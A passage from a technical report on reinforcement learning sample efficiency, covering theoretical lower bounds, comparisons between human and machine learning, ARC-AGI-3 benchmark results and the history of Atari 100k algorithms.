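Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) proved the original theorem in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. They showed that, up to a logarithmic factor, this expression is both a lower bound for every algorithm and an upper bound for a very simple one. That algorithm queries every state-action pair equally often, counts how often each next state follows, and plans as if those frequencies were the true probabilities.

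The factor SA appears because, in the worst case, nothing the learner learns about one pair applies to another. The factor 1/ε² comes from averaging out randomness, since halving the error of an average takes four times as much data. The horizon matters because small errors in the estimated probabilities accumulate over many steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and an acceptable error of 5 out of a possible 100, the expression comes to 400 million queries, or 40,000 for each pair.

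Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the lower-bound proof that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. They give a new proof for learners that decide in advance how often to query each state-action pair, and cite a 2020 proof by Feng and colleagues for learners that adapt their queries. They also show that the simple algorithm matches their lower bound up to a constant factor at every level of accuracy. In the worst case, then, no new method can slow the growth in the number of samples needed as problems get bigger or longer or require more accuracy.

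The qualification about constant factors matters because a tenfold gain is itself a constant factor. For the same target accuracy, the constants in Zurek and Chen's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 100 million. Most of this gap probably comes from loose steps in the proofs rather than waste in the algorithm, but the theorem still doesn't exclude a one-off tenfold saving.

The bound also explains why no learner can treat every situation separately. The coding agent's state is all the text it has seen so far, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 10,000 tokens. An agent that learned about each one independently would never make progress. Since coding agents improve, they must apply what they learn in one state to similar ones.

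### Why good features may not be enough

A simple way to generalize between states is to describe each state and action with d numbers, called features, and estimate the action's value as a weighted sum of its features. If d is 50, the learner seems to have only 50 weights to find, however many states there are.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that good features do not guarantee efficient learning. Even if weighted sums of the features come close to the true values under every policy, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The same is true if a linear rule on the features picks the best action every time. Both results hold even in tasks without randomness where the learner knows in advance where every action leads and has only the reward left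 to learn.

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) explains how this happens, and its analysis applies to the lock. About 1,800 features are enough to give every code its own list of numbers, with any two lists nearly perpendicular. Using the right code's list as the weights gives a sum of 1 for that code and a sum within 0.25 of zero for every other code. The features therefore represent the reward fairly accurately. But a person could have written all the lists without knowing which code is right, so they contain no clue to it, and the learner still needs 500,000 attempts.

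Van Roy and Dong also show that informative features make learning fast. If the error is small enough relative to the number of features, the features must contain information about the reward. With ten features and an error of at most 0.003, about 280 trials are enough to find a nearly optimal action, however many actions there are.

Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not pathological, because almost all possible sets of features produce one. This argument is good if the features are unrelated to the task, but less convincing for a pretrained language model, whose features come from predicting text about similar tasks.

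Perfectly accurate features don't always solve the problem either. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári constructed tasks in which the values of actions under the best policy are exactly linear in known features and the learner has a simulator. The learner still needs a number of queries exponential in either the number of features or the number of steps. In these tasks, the advantage of the best action is exponentially small near the end of an episode, where random rewards hide it, and becomes large only near the start. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) shows that the difficulty remains with far fewer actions. If a task has no randomness and its values are exactly linear, however, a learner can solve it after at most d unsuccessful episodes,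 where d is the number of features.

The limit can be avoided more generally if the features fit the values under every policy, not only the best one. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, proved that about d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples are then enough, regardless of the number of states, where ε is the error of the features. However, the learned policy may fall short of the best one by an amount of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², so the features must be very accurate when the horizon is long.

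### Where a large gain must come from

Given these results, a large gain in sample efficiency can come only from a better prior, richer feedback, better-chosen experiments, or structure in the task. Without at least one of these, a new algorithm can only process the same data better, which improved efficiency on the lock by a factor of two.

| Change to the lock problem | Source of the gain | Average attempts |
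|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500,000 |
| The learner knows the code is a date in a particular century | Better prior | 18,000 |
| 1,000 different codes open the lock | Structure in the task | 1,000 |
| Each dial clicks, and the learner solves one at a time | Richer feedback | 33 |
| Each dial clicks, and the learner turns all the unsolved dials at once | Richer feedback and better-chosen experiments | 9 |

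A prior helps only if it is right. If the code isn't a date, the learner wastes 36,525 attempts before trying anything else. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that for language models, efficient exploration depends on the starting model. If a good answer appears once in 10,000 responses, an algorithm that explores by sampling from the model must draw on the order of 10,000 of them. The alternative is a brute-force search through possible policies, which takes exponentially long. This limit applies to the number of responses generated, even if the algorithm needs few rewards.

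The value of richer feedback depends on how the steps of a task combine to produce the score. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learners limited to a fixed set of recorded episodes, each scored once at the end. If the score is 1 only when every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes for a task of H steps. If the score is the sum of the rewards for each step, seeing only the total instead of each reward raises the requirement by just a factor of H, from order H³/ε² to order H⁴/ε². A lock that displayed the number of correct digits would be this easier kind of task, and a learner could open it in about 30 attempts by changing one dial at a time. Rewarding a coding agent only when all tests pass resembles the ordinary lock, while rewarding it for the share of tests passed is closer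 to a sum.

Two other papers support this more favourable result for sums, provided that the data cover the situations a good policy would encounter. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that learning from recorded data is not inherently harder, statistically, with final scores than with step-by-step scores. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learners that collect their own episodes and see only the final score. But it also presents a two-step task that can be learned from about d²/ε² episodes with a reward for each step, but requires exponentially many in d, the number of dimensions of the reward function, with only a final score.

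A learner can choose better experiments only if it has something to observe. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a combination lock with one good action at each of H steps, where a learner that doesn't adapt its exploration needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. According to *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023), such a lock becomes easy if the learner can see when it has left the right path, because one wrong turn then rules out many policies. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests a strategic exploration method on a much harder version, in which random actions have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of earning the full reward and small bonuses can lead the learner off the path.

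Being able to restart from any state can help just as much. Du and colleagues showed that a learner with a simulator can find a good policy efficiently if values are exactly linear and the best action is clearly better than the rest. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that under the same conditions, a learner limited to ordinary episodes may need exponentially many samples. Restarts are easy in software, as in Li and colleagues' method, but rarely possible with a robot or in a laboratory.

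### Are real tasks like the worst case?

Few real tasks resemble guessing a code, and a theorem about the hardest task in a class may be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 155 tasks from Atari games, the Procgen game benchmark and simple grid worlds. They computed every reachable state and the result of each action in it, sometimes for tens of millions of states, and compared the theoretical bounds with the performance of standard algorithms. The existing bounds were poor predictors of whether the algorithms succeeded.

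A much better predictor was whether the action that gives the best results when all later actions are random is also the best action when all later actions are optimal. This was true in about two-thirds of the tasks. A learner can solve such a task by trying each action repeatedly, playing randomly to the end each time, and keeping the action with the best average result. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps on 80 of the 104 tasks with this property, but on only 15 of the 51 without it.

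The property alone isn't enough, because the lock has it too. The right first digit followed by random digits opens the lock once in 100,000 attempts, and a wrong first digit never does, so a learner would need a huge number of attempts to notice the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed a measure, the effective horizon, that combines how many steps ahead a learner must search exhaustively with how many random attempts it needs after that. For most of the 155 tasks, the effective horizon is much shorter than the task. It also predicts the benefit of adding rewards along the way and of starting from a pretrained policy.

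This is good evidence that many games are much easier than the worst case. But the tasks lasted only 10 to 200 steps and had no randomness, and researchers tend to build benchmarks from learnable tasks. Some real tasks, such as guessing an encryption key, are designed to work like locks, and no gain in sample efficiency will make them easy.

The objection also weakens one argument for pessimism. If worst-case theorems are a poor guide to ordinary tasks, then the fact that a simple algorithm matches the minimax bound is no evidence that today's methods are close to the limit on those tasks. To be ten times more sample-efficient across many ordinary tasks, a new method would have to exploit structure that they share. Theory isn't yet enough to determine how much of this structure exists. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that complete results exist only for relatively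 basic settings; these are far simpler than repairing software.

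## Whether human learning proves that much better algorithms exist

Theory leaves room for a large gain in sample efficiency without showing that anyone can achieve it. Human learning looks like the missing proof, because people learn to drive, program and play new games from a small fraction of the experience that AI systems use. The argument has three premises:

1. People reach the same level of performance with far less experience.
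2. The difference is due to the brain's learning algorithm, not to prior knowledge, the senses or the size of the brain.
3. Researchers can find that algorithm and run it on computers.

The claim about the brain's algorithm is the most doubtful, because several other differences between people and machines could explain much of the gap.

### How much less experience people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. If each word is one token, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, so a million is near the top of the range.

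Patel's other main example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as training, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a human driver, which at 20 to 30 miles per hour takes 7 to 10 million hours, or about 100 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at the same speeds takes roughly 4,000 to 6,000 times the teenager's waking hours. Neither mileage is an exact measure of training data, and Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

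These comparisons are between a person with years of experience and a network that began with random weights. It is fairer to compare an educated person with a pretrained model, and Patel argues that the gap persists there too. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. The experiments described earlier also suggest a gap, since ten steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics took more than 80,000 attempts.

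But in-context learning can be about as sample-efficient as human learning. A pretrained model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example or use new software correctly after reading its manual once. The gap between humans and models is therefore clearest for learning that changes the model's weights.

### Could evolution have done the pretraining?

People inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which might be their equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding at most two bits, for a total of 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each would take 12,500 gigabytes, more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learning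 process and good loss functions, the quantities that learning reduces.

This rules out inherited weights, but not a powerful inherited prior. In the lock example, the hint that the code is a date takes only a few words and saves 96% of the attempts. A short genetic program could likewise make infants expect objects to hold together or be curious about surprising events. Such hints are compact, so engineers could in principle copy them. Finding them is harder, since evolution produced its versions through trials on a vast number of animals.

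### Sight, hearing and touch

Counting words also leaves out most of what a child perceives. Patel estimates that including all the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which still leaves a gap of roughly 100- to 10,000-fold.

The comparison reverses if we count bits, with the child receiving more data than the language model. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, partly from recordings of guinea pig cells, that one human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Two eyes might provide only 12 million, because they see much the same scene. At that rate, a 12-year-old who had been awake for 200 million seconds would have received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at the 3 bits per token that Ord assumed for most of pretraining, contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one-twentieth as many. The two estimates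 differ so much because the visual count includes many nearly identical views of the same room, and nobody knows how many of those bits teach a child anything new.

Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in even fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, makes a similar point about people who are both deaf and blind. He roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain are visual. If people learned well because of the volume of data, blindness from birth should severely impair general intelligence, and it doesn't.

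The reply is convincing about the amount of experience, but less so about the kind. A blind child can still pick things up, drop them, ask questions and notice what happens. People also tend to look for the information they lack, whereas a model in pretraining reads text in an order that doesn't depend on what it has already learned. Some of the human advantage may come from this freedom to experiment rather than from a better learning algorithm.

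### What happens when people lose their prior knowledge

A new driver already knows what roads, pedestrians and red lights are. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured the value of such knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing its underlying structure, reward or shortest route. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The researchers asked them to finish as quickly as possible but didn't explain the goal.

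| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
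| The same textures, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | over 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Hiding the objects among decoys hurt performance more than hiding their meaning did. In this game, knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating was apparently more useful than knowing what they were. Infants seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months, long before they can quickly recognize particular ones.

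In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average probably understates the difficulty, because play stopped after 30 minutes and the people who persisted may have been the better players.

The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 actions on average. The agent, which received an extra reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million, about 1,300 times as many. When new textures hid the familiar cues, another 40 people needed 6,500 actions, while the agent still needed about 4 million. In further tests, the agent was significantly slower only when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, a design built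 on the assumption that similar-looking parts of an image are alike.

Hiding all the visual cues slowed people by a factor of about 11, far less than the 1,300-fold difference between people and the agent. These figures come from different games, so dividing one by the other wouldn't reliably show how much of the difference prior knowledge leaves unexplained. But players in the hardest version still knew about gravity, arrow keys and that games have goals, so prior knowledge speeds people up by at least a factor of 11 in that game. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and had great difficulty finishing it themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment on adults can measure the full value of prior knowledge, because every adult has some.

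### Would a brain-sized model learn as quickly?

Larger networks learn more from each token, so the brain might be sample-efficient simply because it is large. Patel assumes that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. If one synapse counts as one weight, a very rough assumption, the brain is about 20 times larger.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much this would help. With N weights and D training tokens, the prediction error is

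L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the fixed floor, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the error is lowest when a 1% increase in N would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in D. This happens when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The original fit, published in 2022, gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At the optimum, the model-size term A/N^α is therefore β/α = 0.82 times the data term B/D^β. If N becomes infinite, the model-size term disappears. The data term can then rise to 1.82 times its previous value without increasing the total error, which allows D to fall by a factor of

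(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

This is close to Patel's figure of about ten. The corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 give about 7. With the original constants, a model with 20 times as many weights, rather than infinitely many, would need about 4.5 times less data and about 4.4 times as much computation to train.

The saving could be larger in practice. Repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much new text, which might raise the maximum saving to around 30-fold. Companies also train many small models on far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has trained on 100 times the optimal amount, an infinitely large one could match it with about 140 times less data, which is still far short of 50,000 times less.

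Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. If the formula holds so far outside the range of the original experiments, size alone does not explain the gap. But inherited priors or more informative experience, rather than a better algorithm, could put people on a different curve. The formula also describes how well a model predicts text, not how quickly it learns a new task.

### The cortex as an existence proof

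Byrnes's case depends more on the design of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, than on counts of words or miles. The cortex contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. Its design fits in the genome and has changed little since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with the tasks their ancestors faced. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a program with comparable abilities.

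Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has not yet been discovered. He guesses that it could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single consumer graphics processor, and he expects a sudden takeoff to follow its discovery.

Critics reply that the gap has several more ordinary causes. People start with rich priors, and evolution gave them useful rewards such as curiosity. Their brains are larger than today's models and probably use world models to practise in imagination, which language models hardly do in training. AI companies have also had little reason to use data sparingly while text was plentiful. On this view, familiar kinds of methods could close most of the gap, but most of them would use more computation on each sample, which would make training on a single graphics processor less plausible.

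The critics think size matters especially for driving, because the software has to run inside the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses, and a small network needs more data to perform as well as a large one.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's training data. But as far as he knows, no general learning algorithm could learn to drive a real car in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one existed, he argues, self-driving car companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

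One critic answered that such a system might be too big for a car's computer. The critic thought there was about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent with a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. But the critic conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training world models whose knowledge transfers to new situations. Both sides therefore think that current methods lack something, but they disagree about how unfamiliar the missing part will be and how much computation it will need.

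They also disagree about imagined practice. Suppose an agent learns a game from 100 real matches and 40 million imagined ones. It uses very few environment samples, but Byrnes thinks the 40 million should still count in a comparison with people. A person who plays chess in their head pays little attention to the outside world, so imagined practice uses up some of their limited time. This is a reasonable objection to treating such an agent as humanlike. It matters less to an engineer, who may find imagined matches much easier to run than real ones.

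The human example shows that no law of nature prevents learning as efficient as a person's, but the algorithm may not be simple. The genome's 0.75 gigabytes could hold nearly 20 million lines of code at 40 characters per line, although only part of the genome concerns the brain. It's also unclear whether the cortex is what makes people learn so efficiently. Some researchers suspect that it learns to predict its input much as a language model does, and that the important difference lies in the deeper brain regions that guide its learning. Byrnes's driving example shows that something is missing, but that could be one new algorithm or several known ones that nobody has yet combined on a large scale.

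Computers may already be fast enough to run the brain's learning algorithm. One very uncertain estimate puts the brain's computation over a lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century without working out the algorithm. Human learning shows that the algorithm exists but doesn't show how long it will take to find, so people who agree that something fundamental is missing can disagree completely about timing. Some expect a sudden breakthrough, while others conclude that human-level AI is far away.

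### Learning unfamiliar games

If people learn quickly mainly because of a better algorithm, their advantage should be clearest on tasks that are new to both people and machines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of 135 such tasks. Each is a game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with several increasingly hard levels. The player must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed to exclude levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

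The score depends on the number of actions. An action is a move that the player submits to the game. Reasoning and the use of outside tools between moves don't count. For each completed level, the score is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. A small bonus is available for beating the human figure. If the person took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. Later levels have more weight, and a level that the system fails to complete scores zero. To save money, the foundation stops a system after five times the median human number of actions, so every completed level earns about 4% or more. A total below 1% therefore means that the system completed very few levels.

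| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not tested |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four leading models in the March paper. ARC Prize's official table, *Results*, lists the 100% for GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's announcement, which gives the lower figure for the standard setup. A score of 70.3% could mean the model completed every level with about 19% more actions than the median person, or that it was faster on most levels and failed some.

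Humans can solve 100% of the games, as is often repeated, in the sense that at least two people completed each one in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people. A typical person would not score 100%. On the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. The Decoder warned at launch that the human and machine figures were not on the same scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the formula used for machines, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

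The two setups differ in how much information the model retains between moves. In July, the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. By September, the standard setup let a model carry forward notes of its choice, while the adapted setup also preserved its reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup arguably gives a fairer comparison with human players.

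The harness, which is the software around the model, clearly contributed to Astra's 99.9%, but it can't be the whole explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the harness. However, with similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on easier games, and Astra also did far better than Sol on the standard setup.

These results could reflect better learning or better priors. The models' weights stay fixed during the test, so they can learn about a game only in context. They do learn this way, since the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and using them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this impressive despite long-standing doubts about deep learning, but pointed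 out that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or how the system works.

Much of this ability to learn quickly must come from earlier training. Constantin notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that most of the necessary skill was already in the weights. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that companies could generate huge numbers of similar tasks for practice. The benchmark's designers believe this happened with the two earlier versions, perhaps unintentionally, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code even though it wasn't in the prompt. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. If so, earlier practice with grids would be especially useful.

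The benchmark score also doesn't account for the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The results are strong evidence of sample efficiency measured in game actions, but they don't meet this report's test for a paradigm shift, because the models' prior knowledge was not held fixed. They also don't show that training has become more sample-efficient. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in ARC Prize's table. Three companies reached such scores within months, so a secret new learning algorithm at one of them is an unlikely explanation.

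The results nevertheless weaken the argument from human learning, because they show that a pretrained network can learn a small unfamiliar game in as few actions as a person. Such quick learning evidently doesn't require the brain's algorithm. The remaining case for an undiscovered algorithm rests on the huge amount of data needed to train such a network, and on skills that take longer to learn and have to last, such as driving, which a teenager can learn in 20 hours and still do years later. Most of the games take a person only a few minutes, and playing them doesn't change the model's weights.

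## How large and how sudden earlier jumps were

The history of machine learning is a better guide to timing than human learning, because it includes both steady improvement and a few abrupt changes of method. The longest measured record comes from Atari video games, where the amount of experience a system needed to reach a given level of play fell about 500-fold in under seven years. Very little of that gain has carried over to language models, which improved through other kinds of changes.

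### From 39 days of play to two hours

In 2015, DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A newer test, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours.

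Researchers usually report human-normalized scores:

normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. This standard is modest because the reference player had only about two hours of practice. On the full range of Atari games, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average at 1,230 on this scale for human world records and 112 for one of the strongest programs. The 26 games are also a favourable selection. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) points out that none of them requires advanced exploration or memory.

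In 2021, a program called EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance on these games with 500 times fewer frames. That is nine doublings of sample efficiency in about 80 months, or one every nine months.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) covers the earlier part of this trend on 57 games. It uses published training curves to find how many frames each new algorithm needed to match an older one. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older algorithm was used for comparison. In simulated robot control, the doubling time averaged 11 months for learners given the exact state of the simulation and 5 months for learners given only images.

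At a doubling time of 10 to 18 months, a tenfold gain takes about three to five years, so a gain of that size over that period was ordinary progress on these benchmarks. A paradigm shift would have to produce it much faster, or in many other kinds of task as well.

Progress was also uneven. Dorner found almost none on the 57 games in 2016. It resumed in 2017 with distributional methods, which predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of only the average. Other researchers quickly refined these methods and combined them with older ideas. The record for matching DQN was set in 2018 and still stood when the study ended in 2020.

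Some of the gain came from tuning. Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient when trained on little data after researchers changed its settings, mainly by making it update its network more often. One tuned version used 32 times as much computation per sample. Earlier researchers had little reason to try such settings, because game frames were so easy to generate. Over the same period, the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold, to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years of play. Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in the best scores to this extra experience.

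The trend can't continue for long. If it did, a simulated two-legged walker would learn a passable walk from a single sample within about six years of the study, which is almost certainly impossible.

### What each step added

DQN learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it sees a reward r and a new situation s′, and it moves its estimate towards the target

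r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. Every action therefore gives it something to learn from, even if the game is far from over. DQN also stores its experiences and samples from them at random, which is called experience replay. It makes one update for every four actions and uses 32 stored experiences each time, so it learns from each experience about eight times. A plain policy gradient method learns from it once and discards it.

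The next step was to learn a world model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced the 100,000-action test and SimPLe, a program that trains a neural network to imitate the game and then practises inside the imitation. SimPLe's median score was only 0.144. A version of Rainbow with more frequent updates and no world model soon reached 0.189, so SimPLe's early advantage probably came more from extra computation per frame than from its world model.

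Planning by search made a bigger difference. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, predicts the reward and the next situation for a proposed action, and uses these predictions to look several moves ahead. The search usually finds a better action than the policy would have chosen on its own, and MuZero then trains the policy to imitate the search. The policy can therefore learn in detail which actions are good from a single real frame.

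With only two hours of experience, however, MuZero's predictions were too inaccurate for this to work well. EfficientZero added a second source of feedback by comparing its prediction of the next situation with what actually happened, so its world model could learn from every frame, including the many without a reward. This change and a correction for outdated experience raised the median score from 0.227 to 1.090.

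BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") reached similar scores in 2023 without planning. It uses a much larger network than DQN and makes up to eight updates per action. Each update uses 32 stored experiences, so BBF can learn from each experience about 256 times. A network trained so many times on a small amount of early data tends to keep the behavior it learned first, so BBF periodically resets part of the network to random weights and retrains it on stored experience.

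*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to robot control. It also uses its latest world model to re-estimate the value of old situations, which makes old experience more useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected the following scores for the 100,000-action test.

| Agent | Year | Main addition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Practice inside a learned imitation of the game | 0.443 | 0.144 |
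| MuZero | 2019 | Search with a learned world model | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR | 2020 | Predicting its own future internal states | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Checking the world model's predictions against each new frame | 1.945 | 1.090 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | One set of settings for more than 150 tasks | 1.120 | 0.490 |
| BBF | 2023 | Large network, repeated updates and resets | 2.247 | 0.917 |
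| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Better search and re-estimated values for old experience | 2.428 | 1.286 |

The biggest jump, to EfficientZero, surprised people in the field. In October 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* reported that the best median score at this data limit was 0.28, described that as far from human level, and tested its own agent on 200 million frames instead. A year later, EfficientZero's median was above human level. EfficientZero was MuZero with a few additions, so the jump did not require a new kind of method.

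EfficientZero V2's mean of 2.428 exaggerates how well it plays in general. Five of the 26 games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) contribute about three-quarters of the total. It beat the human score on 15 games. On Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, it got zero points, no better than random play. On Private Eye, where rewards are also rare, it scored 100 points against the human player's 69,571.

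### Slower progress since 2021

Scores on Atari 100k have risen much less since EfficientZero. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still treated EfficientZero V2 as the record holder more than a year after its release. *Simulus* (2025) combined several improvements to world models and reached a median score of 0.982. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained world models to predict which parts of the screen would change, and improved existing agents by 10 to 45% across several benchmarks.

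One of the best results of 2026 comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which returns to DQN's basic approach and looks for the reasons it becomes unstable. One reason is a feedback loop. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action in similar situations, including the one that comes next. The action then looks like the best next move too, so the training target rises, and the estimate rises with it. In the worst case, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. That is 100 when r is 1 and γ is 0.99. The researchers broke the loop by excluding the rewarded action when calculating the next target.

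Their agent beat the human score on 14 games and reached a median of 1.045. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of scores, was 1.070, compared with 1.045 for BBF. On two of the four games they examined, reusing data for four updates per action worked better than for fewer, but eight could make performance worse.

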